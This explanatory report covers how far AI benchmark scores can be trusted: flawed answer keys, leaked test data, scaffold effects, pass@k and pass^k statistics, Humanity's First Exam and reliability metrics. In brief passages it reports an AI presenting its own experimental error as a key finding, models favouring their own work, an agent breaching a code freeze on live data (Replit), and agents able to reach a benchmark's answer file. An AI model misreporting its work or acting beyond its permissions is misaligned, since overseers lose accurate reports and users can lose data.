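A script's score also depends on the answer key. Yao and colleagues worded τ-bench's tasks carefully, but 24 of the 50 airline tasks turned out to be flawed. If all 24 flaws made the script reject the right outcome, an agent that served every customer correctly would score 52%. An agent that scored 90% would have passed 45 tasks, and at least 19 of those would be flawed, since only 26 tasks are sound. Passing a flawed task may mean only that the agent matched a wrong answer.

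Buyers can rarely check whether a benchmark score measures what it claims to measure, and experts can't always do so either. Epoch AI reviews other groups' benchmarks, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the latest results in *The Epoch Brief* in October. Epoch rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and didn't have enough information to reach a verdict on another four.

Leaked answers raise scores. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and published test questions can end up in it even if nobody intends to cheat. Discussions of a question or close copies of it can help a model too. When a benchmark becomes popular, researchers also try many training methods and keep those that raise the score, so over time their methods come to suit that benchmark in particular. Bean and colleagues suggest keeping some tasks secret and including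 a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the test in their training data and remove it.

A model may have seen the solutions to SWE-bench Verified in training. The benchmark consists of 500 problems, each checked by people, that a model has to fix by writing code. They come from popular open-source Python projects, which have published their own fixes. By June 2026, the top scores were also near the maximum. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, cited a leaderboard on which Claude Fable 5 led with 95.0%. At that level, the margin of error from the choice of tasks alone is about two percentage points either way, so the test could no longer separate the best models with any confidence.

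Fable 5 did much worse on FrontierCode, a coding test from the AI company Cognition that also requires code to meet the standards of a working product. It scored 29.3% on the hardest set of tasks, according to Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained*. This doesn't prove that SWE-bench's answers had leaked, because the FrontierCode tasks are harder as well as more strictly marked. But a software company that took 95% to mean that Fable 5 could handle 19 out of 20 programming jobs would have been badly mistaken.

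One way to check for leaked knowledge is to repeat a test with material too new to have been in much of the training data. Epoch AI did this with Slay the Spire, a nearly decade-old strategy video game that models have learned a lot about. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games at the basic difficulty and 17% at the hardest. Epoch then had models play the sequel, released in 2026, and Astra won 35% of its games at the hardest setting. That setting is easier than the original's, so the two figures don't show how much prior knowledge helped, but they suggest that Astra's results didn't come only from what it had learned about the original game.

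### The same model in a different setup

GPT-6.2 Astra's results on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the software around the model. It scored 100% in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verified the 100% score, so there is no suggestion of cheating.

OpenAI's earlier score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra also relied on a software adapter. MindStudio explains that the adapter lets the model keep its reasoning from one step to the next, and that this may be realistic if products such as ChatGPT and Codex normally do the same. A customer who uses the model through software that discards its reasoning after each step may get results closer to the standard score.

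The choice of setup can make comparisons between models misleading, and can even reverse their ranking. MindStudio objects that OpenAI's launch chart put Astra's result with the adapter next to older models' results from less favourable setups. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. That puts Fable about nine points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra if both use the standard setup, but 21 points behind if Astra uses the adapted one. A buyer can learn little about the models from the second comparison unless Fable gets the same help.

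Testing every model in the same setup makes the comparison between models fairer, but it can leave out protections that customers normally have. OpenAI compared how often computer-using agents cause unintended harm by running GPT-6 Astra and its competitors in the same generic scaffold, without Auto-review and other protections that OpenAI's customers normally have. A customer choosing a product would learn more from a test of each product as sold.

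### Do scores predict real work?

The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects in fields including architecture, animation, data analysis and web design. Human judges compare an agent's work with a paid professional's, and the agent succeeds if a client would accept its work as equal or better. When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, the model that had scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Much of the gap between Fable 5's two scores reflects the subject matter, since fixing Python code has little in common with animation, but a client could still have expected it to fail on about five projects out of six.

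Epoch AI tested models on the kind of work its own staff do. In the first round, published in October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model received about as much background as a new employee would, and had its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

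Epoch graded the models' work against the requirements it sets for its employees, with 100% meaning that it could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each, but *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that this was still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of that work if a person had submitted it. A score of 65% also doesn't mean that the models did about two-thirds of the job, since they may have met mainly the easier requirements.

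In a pilot experiment on other language models, Astra set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, which could have led Epoch to publish a false conclusion. Fable 5.1 made a more visible mistake when it designed a chart with far too much information, despite having many examples of Epoch's style.

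Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported the next round in November. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. Epoch's staff did the marking by hand, but this preference is worrying for benchmarks in general, since Bean and colleagues found that 17.1% used a language model as a judge for at least part of the scoring.

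Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on Epoch's staff tasks in November and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index. In October, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 on the index by 169 to 166, but they tied on the staff tasks. That lead is small, as Astra's own score had been 166 when Lee published the breakdown by subject. A buyer choosing between leading models could not have used the index to predict which would do better at Epoch's work.

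The 17-point difference is also uncertain. In a set of 11 tasks, one task on which one model met every requirement and the other met none would change the difference by about nine points, so two such tasks could account for the whole gap. Each task was attempted only once, so luck could also have contributed. Epoch also changes the set as models improve. It dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing tasks that models can do keeps the test difficult but lowers the average score, which makes the models look less useful than they are.

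Another test of professional work ranks the two models in the opposite order. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and computer chips, built GDPx from 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, though they consider it bad at software engineering. They chose fields in which they expect the most advanced models to matter most and left out others, such as government and real estate. Epoch chose tasks that its own employees do. Both choices are reasonable, but neither ranking would necessarily hold for work at an insurance company.

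### What benchmark scores can support

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, which is a good reason to think they measure something real. On the hardest tasks in FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 5.7%. The Remote Labor Index, which uses human judgments of freelance projects, puts them in the same order, with 15.8%, 8.3% and 6.3%. Fable 5 scored about twice as high as Opus 4.8 on both. Three models are too few to prove much, because they would fall into the same order by chance one time in six. But Epoch also combines many benchmarks into a single index, which would make little sense if their results were unrelated.

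Benchmarks also track large changes well. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% even without the adapted setup. Chance can't plausibly explain a rise that large. The rise on the Remote Labor Index, from 2.5% to 15.8%, is harder to credit to the models alone, because the newer ones also had better scaffolds. But whether the model or the scaffold improved hardly matters to a company deciding whether to retry a job that AI couldn't do last year.

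Outsiders can also rerun a benchmark to check a developer's score. Epoch's study would be much harder to repeat because it depends on its staff's judgment of what good work looks like.

These strengths justify using benchmarks to draw up a shortlist and follow progress over the years, but not to support a claim about a particular quality. Psychologists check that a test agrees with other tests of the same quality (convergent validity) and that it doesn't agree too closely with tests of different qualities (discriminant validity). If scores on a "harmlessness" benchmark closely tracked scores in mathematics, the benchmark might be measuring general capability instead. AI benchmarks can correlate for this reason, because larger and better-trained models tend to improve at many things at once.

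A correlation across all models also does little to help users choose between the best two. Height and weight are correlated across a whole population, but among people of nearly the same height, the taller one is often lighter. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have similar scores on Epoch's index, and Epoch found the difference that mattered to it only when it tried both models on its own work. Trials with human users can also reveal such differences, and reliability measures can still separate agents whose accuracy is close to the maximum.

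Repeating a test can't fix its flaws either. τ-bench's script will mark the 24 flawed airline tasks the same way every time, and a second laboratory that follows the instructions exactly will get the same wrong results.

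## Will it give the right answer every time?

Testers can run a task several times to find out whether an AI that succeeded once will succeed again. They then have to decide whether one successful run is enough to pass or every run has to succeed.

### One success or all of them

Suppose an agent has a probability p of completing a certain task on any one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that all k succeed is p^k. Averaging over the tasks in a benchmark gives three measures:

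pass@1 = average of p

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = average of p^k

Pass@k suits someone who can easily check results and try again. It became a standard measure after OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, an early model for writing code. Codex solved 28.8% of the short programming problems in a benchmark called HumanEval with one attempt each, and 70.2% with 100 attempts each, counting a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. A programmer with automatic tests could benefit from the extra attempts by using the tests to find a program that works. Without a check like that, the programmer would have no way to choose among the 100 programs.

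Pass^k measures how likely an agent is to succeed in all k attempts at a task, so it suits users who rely on every run. An airline, for example, can't simply retry after its agent cancels the wrong passenger's flight. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, completed just over 60% of the benchmark's retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts, was below 25%.

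The measures can diverge widely, as they do for the airline's two agents, A and B. Both score 90%, but A always fails the same tenth of the tasks, while B has a one in ten chance of failing each task.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | 90% | almost 100% |
| pass^8 | 90% | 43% |

B looks better to a programmer who can retry but much worse to an airline that can't. As k rises further, pass^k falls towards the share of tasks that an agent never fails, which is 90% for A and zero for B.

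The difference only matters if the same tasks come up again. If eight customers bring requests drawn at random from the airline's work, A and B each have a 43% chance of getting all eight right, because either agent has a 90% chance of success on each request. The airline only needs pass@1 to estimate how many complaints to expect. It needs repeated runs to learn whether an agent will keep succeeding at the tasks it got right in a trial, and whether the airline can list the tasks the agent will get wrong.

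Pass^k also combines consistency with accuracy, so an agent can score badly by being inconsistent or by failing the same tasks every time. Rabanser and colleagues therefore score the consistency of outcomes separately from accuracy.

Testers have to estimate these figures from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the standard estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

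pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Suppose an agent succeeds in five runs out of six and the tester wants pass^4. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six runs, and five of them avoid the failed run, so the estimate is one third. The more obvious method, raising the observed success rate of 5/6 to the fourth power, gives 48%. On average, that method makes agents look more reliable than they are.

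### Why the same request gets different answers

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The chosen token is added to the text that the model uses to calculate the next set of probabilities, so a different word early in a long chain of reasoning can lead to a different answer.

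A setting called the temperature, T, controls how random the choice is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If one token has a 90% chance at temperature 1 and the only alternative has 10%, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes the chances to about 99% and 1%. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token.

Lowering the temperature makes answers more alike but doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. If the most likely answer is wrong, the system will give it nearly every time. An agent like B might become more like A, which would help an airline that knows where the failures are.

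Even at temperature zero, the same request can produce different text, because computers round numbers as they calculate. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Chips that run language models keep more digits, but they add a great many numbers, and the order can depend on how many other customers' requests the server is processing at the same time. The differences are tiny and usually have no effect, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks.

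Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They asked one of Alibaba's Qwen models about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, so variation in wording doesn't always mean unreliability. When the team rewrote the calculations so that the number of simultaneous requests no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers matched, but the model ran more slowly.

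Agents have further sources of variation. A web search may return different pages on different days, and τ-bench's simulated customer may phrase the same request differently each time. A low pass^8 on τ-bench therefore reflects some variation in the conversation as well as in the agent.

Repetition can also reveal safety problems. Broadwater (2026) borrowed an idea from engineers who put hardware under extreme stress to make weak parts fail early. The method samples the same prompts many times under controlled conditions, such as a fixed temperature, to find failures that a benchmark that tests many topics once each would probably miss.

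### Cleaning the answer key

Wrong answer keys, like those for τ-bench's airline tasks, also make reliability hard to judge, because nobody can tell a system that never fails from one that fails on a few easy questions. Researchers may dismiss the remaining errors as faults in the test.

For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Joshua Vendrow and colleagues went through questions from 15 popular benchmarks and corrected or removed those with wrong or ambiguous answers, so that flawed questions would no longer explain models' mistakes. They called the results platinum benchmarks because the usual human-supplied answers, known as "gold" labels, weren't good enough. Leading models still made mistakes on the cleaned questions, including elementary math word problems. Some of the mistakes followed a pattern. For example, when a question asked which of two events happened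 second, some models tended to name the first.

Vendrow and colleagues concentrated on the answer key. A newer benchmark also repeats each question and tests variations of it.

### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) on 24 November 2026 to measure how reliably models do things that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The test's name refers to Humanity's Last Exam, which instead has 2,500 questions at expert level.

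Humanity's First Exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family consists of a seed prompt and three variations, which change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the testers sampled each prompt six times and gave the models no system prompt, web search or code. The main measure, family pass^4, gives a model credit for a family only if it gets all 16 answers right, four for each prompt. By the standard estimate, one wrong answer among a model's 24 for a family would cut its score for that family from 1 to one third.

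DeepMind tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading providers. The best five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, but their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra led with 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on family pass^4. Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, had a family pass^4 of 80.5%, and Claude Fable 5.2 had 73.7%. The weakest model scored 18.6%.

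The counterpart, family pass@4, gives credit for solving a family at least once. Kelly and colleagues found that twelve representative models, including the strongest and the weakest, all scored between 98.5% and 100% on this measure. A buyer who saw only those scores could reasonably choose the cheapest model, although the weakest one would fail to give 16 correct answers for about four families in five.

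The ranking also differs from the one on professional work. Fable 5.2 beat Astra by 17 points on tasks that Epoch AI took from its own staff's work, but trails Astra by almost 19 points here. Companies may therefore need different models depending on whether they want a research assistant or a machine to read labels.

### Where the errors fall

If Astra's errors were spread evenly and independently, it would get 16 answers in a row right about 70% of the time (0.978^16). It actually scored 92.4%. On the same assumption, the top five's single-attempt scores of 96% to 98% would imply family scores of 52% to 72%, but their average was 85.8%. The errors must therefore be concentrated in certain families.

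The same figures show that Astra's errors are concentrated. Astra gets 2.2% of its answers wrong, which is an average of 0.35 errors per family of 16. But only 7.6% of families contain any errors, and those that do contain about 4.6 on average. If the errors were independent, they would usually come singly, and that average would be about 1.2. Astra is therefore closer to agent A than a comparison of 97.8% with 92.4% might suggest. It has weak spots that someone could look for and avoid, although it doesn't fail there every time.

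Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. These include misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%), according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). Pictures appear in 316 of the 544 prompts, or 58%. Even if all the other errors occurred on text-only prompts, a prompt with a picture would still be about twice as likely to get a wrong answer as one without.

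Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning before the answer improved results far less on visual perception than on text and symbolic tasks. A model that has misread a picture may reason carefully from the wrong facts. The overall scores probably overstate the problem for a company that processes only typed text, but they may understate it for one that reads meters or counts stock from photographs.

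A low family score can have two causes. The model may give varying answers to the same prompt, or it may answer three of the prompts correctly every time and always fail the fourth. Running the model several times and taking the most common answer might fix the first problem, but it would not help with the second, where the model can't handle a change in wording or layout.

### Questions that models had already failed

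The scores don't show how often models fail on ordinary easy questions, because DeepMind chose the seed prompts partly for causing failures. It first tried each candidate prompt four times on five earlier models: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It kept a prompt only if at least one model got it wrong at least once.

This filter strongly favours difficult questions. If each model had a one in five chance of failing a question, at least one error in the 20 attempts would be almost certain. If the chance were one in a thousand, the question would have only about a 2% chance of passing the filter. Most of the easy questions people ask a chatbot may well have a failure rate that low. Astra's failure rate on them is therefore probably much lower than 2.2%, but the exam can't measure how much lower.

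DeepMind had a good reason for the filter, since questions that every model always answers correctly add expense to a test without helping to distinguish the models. But the choice of models for the filter could affect the ranking, because only one of the five was OpenAI's. If new models share weaknesses with their predecessors, the questions would tend to be harder for Google's and Anthropic's models, which could explain some of OpenAI's lead.

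The topics are biased too. Kelly and colleagues started from widely shared social media posts about embarrassing mistakes by models. They required each seed to be simple to explain, to need no expertise, and to have "shock value", meaning that a leading model's failure on it would look absurd. Absurd failures damage trust, but they aren't necessarily the most harmful. A plausible error in a contract could go unnoticed for years and do more harm than a miscount of coffee mugs.

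Human raters also made mistakes. According to Faisal, for every seed in the final set, at least three of four raters answered correctly, which is some protection against wrong answer keys. But the raters averaged only 90.8% on a single attempt, below Astra's 97.8% on the whole exam. Their 90.8% isn't comparable with Astra's 92.4%, because Astra had to be right 16 times to earn credit and the raters only once. If people had to meet the same standard, they would probably lose credit for many families through tiredness and carelessness.

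The exam also gave models no tools, which limits what it can predict about finished products. Kelly and colleagues left tools out deliberately, to measure the models rather than the software around them. A product that can run code might do better at counting letters or adding prices. It could also do worse, because a job with more steps gives errors more chances to occur and build up.

DeepMind published only 112 of the prompts and kept the other 432 private to try to stop the answers from leaking. It is also running a public competition until 15 December for everyday questions that current models get wrong, and the winning entries should help shape future versions of the benchmark. Those versions will probably also be biased towards questions that models fail, so a fall in scores from one version to the next might only mean that the contestants found harder questions.

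### How many runs are enough

Because the exam has only 136 families, its scores are fairly uncertain. DeepMind estimated the uncertainty by resampling the results 10,000 times. It drew whole families rather than single prompts because the four prompts in a family tend to succeed or fail together. For Astra's 92.4%, the 95% margin of error from the choice of families is at most about 4.5 percentage points either way. That is small enough to distinguish Astra from Fable 5.2 but not from a model a point or two behind.

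Results for a single task are much less certain. *Don’t Pass@𝑘*, a paper on the statistics of testing models, proposes replacing pass@k with an estimate of the underlying probability of success and a range around it. In the simplest version, the tester starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely and updates this after each run. If an agent succeeds six times out of six, the best estimate is 87.5%, and the 95% range runs from about 59% to nearly 100%. Six successes therefore give a user some grounds for confidence, but an agent that fails one time in four would also succeed six times in a row almost 18% of the time. The method can also distinguish partly correct answers, refusals and formatting errors, which pass-or-fail scoring treats alike.

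Measuring very low failure rates takes far more runs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues compare a system that succeeds 99.9% of the time with one that succeeds 99.999% of the time. In a million requests, the first would fail about 1,000 times and the second about ten. To estimate a failure rate p with a standard error of ε, a tester needs roughly p/ε² runs. For a failure rate of one in 100,000 and a standard error a tenth of that size, Kim and colleagues calculate that the tester would need ten million runs, and they look for ways to use fewer.

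Humanity's First Exam collects 3,264 answers from each model. If a future model got them all right and the answers were independent, a tester could be 95% confident only that its failure rate on such questions was below about one in 1,100. Answers within a family are related, so the real assurance would be weaker.

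## Can reliability be scored separately from accuracy?

Repeating a task shows whether an agent's results vary, but an unreliable agent can have other faults. It may misread a reworded request, give up when a tool breaks, claim to be sure when it is wrong, or do serious damage when it fails. Rabanser and colleagues built twelve metrics to cover these faults as well as variation. They intended the metrics to be independent of accuracy, but several are not fully independent.

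### Four qualities from safety engineering

The framework's four dimensions (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety) come from requirements common to aviation, nuclear power, car-making and other industries where a failure can kill people.

Consistency means that the same inputs always produce the same behaviour, which US aviation rules require of flight-critical software. Robustness means continuing to work when conditions get worse. Aircraft sensors, for example, have to pass tests at extreme temperatures, in turbulence and under vibration. Predictability means knowing where failures are likely. Nuclear regulators model thousands of ways a reactor could fail, because engineers can plan for failures they expect. Safety concerns the damage a failure causes, and aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

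The comparison is weakest for predictability, because nuclear engineers study a reactor from the outside, whereas the metrics for agents depend on asking the agent how confident it is. Rabanser and colleagues chose this method because most companies use leading models through an interface that hides the models' internal calculations. They also define "safety" narrowly, to cover the harm an agent does in ordinary work but not deliberate attacks.

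They don't define reliability as a probability, as engineers do, because they think researchers haven't yet agreed on what counts as a failure for an agent, what mix of tasks it will face, or under what conditions. Their scores run from 0 to 1, but an overall score of 0.87 doesn't represent an 87% probability.

### Scoring one agent

Suppose an airline gives an agent four tasks and runs each one five times. The agent succeeds in all five runs of two tasks, three runs of the third and one run of the fourth. That is 14 successes in 20 runs, or 70% accuracy.

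Outcome consistency depends on the success rate p of each task:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. The airline's four tasks score 1, 1, 0.04 and 0.36, so the agent's outcome consistency, their average, is 0.60. By the same formula, agent A, which always fails the same tasks, scores 1, and agent B, which fails at random, scores 0.64 over many runs.

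Two more consistency metrics compare the actions an agent takes in different runs and the order in which it takes them. An agent that looks up the booking and then the fare in one run, but the fare and then the booking in the next, gets full marks for its choice of actions but loses marks for their order. The last consistency metric covers the use of resources such as money, time and tool calls. It is e^(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over the types of resource. Suppose the airline's agent scores 0.75 for its steps and 0.75 for its use of resources. Averaging these with its outcome consistency gives an overall consistency score of 0.70.

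Robustness has three metrics, for reworded requests, faulty tools and changes in the format of data. All three use the same ratio:

robustness = accuracy under the changed conditions ÷ normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1

If the agent succeeds in 12 of 20 runs with reworded requests, the ratio is 60% ÷ 70%, or 0.86. With faulty tools it succeeds in 13 runs and scores 0.93. With a new data format it succeeds in 15, which would give 1.07, but the score is capped at 1. The average of the three scores is 0.93.

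The predictability metrics require a statement of confidence after each run. Rabanser and colleagues show why confidence matters with a case involving Air Canada. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, and nothing in its answer suggested that it might be wrong. He bought a full-fare ticket, the airline refused the refund, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages.

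Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. Testers sort the runs into groups with similar confidence, then calculate

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of runs in the group) × |success rate − average confidence|

The calibration score is 1 minus this error. Suppose the airline's agent states 90% confidence in the ten runs of its two best tasks, all of which succeed, and 80% in the other ten, four of which succeed. The gaps are 10 and 40 percentage points, so the error is 0.25 and the score is 0.75.

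Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures. Testers pair every successful run with every failed one and count how often the successful run had the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. The agent's 14 successes and six failures make 84 pairs. Confidence was higher for the success in 60 of them and equal in 24, so the score is 72/84, or 0.86. Random confidence values would score 0.5 on average. An agent that stated 70% every time would also score 0.5, despite having perfect calibration here. The airline couldn't use that agent's confidence to decide which bookings to check.

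The Brier score combines both qualities:

Brier score = 1 − average of (c − y)²

The stated confidence is c, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Elsewhere, the name usually refers to the average alone, so lower is better. The agent scores 0.80, mostly because of six tasks that it failed after stating 80% confidence in success. This is its entire predictability score.

To score safety, a language model checks the record of each run for broken rules and grades the severity of each violation as low, medium or high. The metric converts these grades to 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

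safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation) × (average severity in those runs)

If the agent skips an identity check in one run (low severity) and refunds far too much in another (high severity), its safety score is 1 − 0.1 × 0.625, or 0.94. Overall reliability leaves out safety and averages consistency, predictability and robustness, which comes to 0.81.

### What 15 models scored

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that a check had found to be sound, and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that requires web searches, file handling and multi-step reasoning.

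The models ran every task five times. GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each request, with typing errors and abbreviations like those of real users. In the fault test, each tool call had a 20% chance of a simulated fault, such as a timeout or a server error. In the format test, the testers renamed data fields and changed the date and time formats.

They concluded that accuracy had risen steadily over 24 months while reliability had improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Princeton University's public website for the results, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, still lists the same 15 models. It has no results for Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra or anything later, so it doesn't show whether the trend has continued.

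Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google allows a comparison of older and newer models on GAIA.

| GAIA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | April 2025 | May 2026 | March 2025 | February 2026 |
| Accuracy | 46.7% | 79.2% | 52.5% | 76.2% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Consistency in order of steps | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
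| Consistency overall | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Calibration | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Discrimination | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Overall reliability | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Accuracy and reliability use different scales, so it is fairer to compare their gains as shares of the remaining distance to a perfect score. From the older Flash model to the newer one, accuracy on GAIA rose by 61% of that distance and overall reliability by 38%. On τ-bench the figures were 53% and 50%, so reliability improved almost as much as accuracy.

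Overall consistency rose by only 0.04 or 0.05 between these pairs of models. Outcome consistency rose by 0.10 or more, but the newer models varied the order of their steps more. That may bother an auditor who has to follow an agent's work, but it won't affect a traveller who only needs the right refund. Consistency also depends on the type of task. Princeton University's *Agent* page lists the consistency of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA.

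Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more from run to run. The test settings may also have contributed. The testers set the temperature to zero where they could, but models that reason at length before answering don't allow this and ran on their default settings. These include most of the newer and larger models, so the settings may have added more randomness to their results than to those of older models.

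Calibration improved clearly in recent models, and Anthropic's Claude models did best. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. The newer Flash model scored 0.57 on GAIA, which is not far above guessing. On τ-bench, dropping the tasks with the lowest stated confidence modestly raised accuracy on the rest for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, but did little for the other models.

Faulty tools and new data formats had little effect on most models, but rewording the requests often had a larger one. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost nearly a third of its accuracy on GAIA when the requests were reworded. Rabanser and colleagues find this difference surprising, since a broken tool seems a bigger obstacle than an informal request. But the fault test was milder than it sounds. According to their pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery,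 before it passes an error to the agent. Only about one in ten faults would reach the agent, which would see an error on about 2% of its calls.

Some rewordings also changed the task. In one GAIA-style example, the agent has to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A supposedly equivalent version names Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the city. Other rewordings may have made tasks harder, so the scores don't measure sensitivity to wording alone.

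Recent models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics could have revealed weaknesses like those behind the Replit incident before release. This is plausible, but they didn't test Replit's agent, and a test would also have needed a situation like Lemkin's code freeze, with live data within the agent's reach.

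### How separate from accuracy are the scores?

Reliability scores mean little unless accuracy is reported with them. An agent that fails every task every time has perfect outcome consistency. If it also states zero confidence and never uses the database, it gets perfect scores for predictability and safety. Its robustness is undefined because the ratio used to calculate it divides by an accuracy of zero.

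Real agents come close to this. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from March 2024, completed 20.5% of the τ-bench tasks, according to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page. Its outcome consistency was 0.76, compared with 0.66 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which completed 71.8%. Haiku's robustness was 0.98, since an agent that rarely succeeds has little accuracy to lose. Its overall reliability was 0.70, almost the same as the 0.72 of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which completed nearly three times as many tasks.

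High accuracy also guarantees high outcome consistency. An agent with accuracy a has an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)². This minimum is zero at 50% accuracy, but 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. Outcome consistency can therefore vary much less among highly accurate agents than among agents with middling accuracy.

Accuracy affects predictability too. An agent that always reported 100% confidence would have calibration and Brier scores equal to its accuracy, and a discrimination score of 0.5. Gemini 3.5 Flash came close to this on τ-bench, with 80.8% accuracy, 0.81 for calibration, 0.82 for its Brier score and 0.52 for discrimination. Its calibration was much better than the older Flash model's 0.60, but it could have improved that much just by completing more tasks, even if its confidence was no better at separating successes from failures. GPT-5.5 did better on GAIA than an always-confident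 agent would, with a predictability score of 0.80 and accuracy of 62.8%.

Using only a few runs also inflates the consistency score. An agent that succeeds half the time on a task should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly. Its measured score is 1, 0.36 or 0.04, depending on how many runs succeed, and averages 0.2. In general, K runs add 4p(1 − p)/K to the expected score, where p is the true success rate. This increase is largest on tasks where the agent is least consistent, so five runs make unreliable agents look somewhat better than they are and narrow the differences between models.

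This formula corrects an error in the preprint, which gave a task zero whenever its runs disagreed at all, so four successes in five runs scored the same as three. Several readers noticed the error, and the final version uses the new formula, though Princeton University's *Methodology* page still shows the old one. The researchers also stopped agents from finding GAIA's answers, which had been in a file the agents could access and in copies of the test online.

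### Who chooses the weights?

The overall reliability score weights consistency, predictability and robustness equally, and different weights can change the ranking. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scores 0.79 overall and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is a year older, scores 0.78. If consistency counted for half of the total and the other two for a quarter each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would lead by about 0.02.

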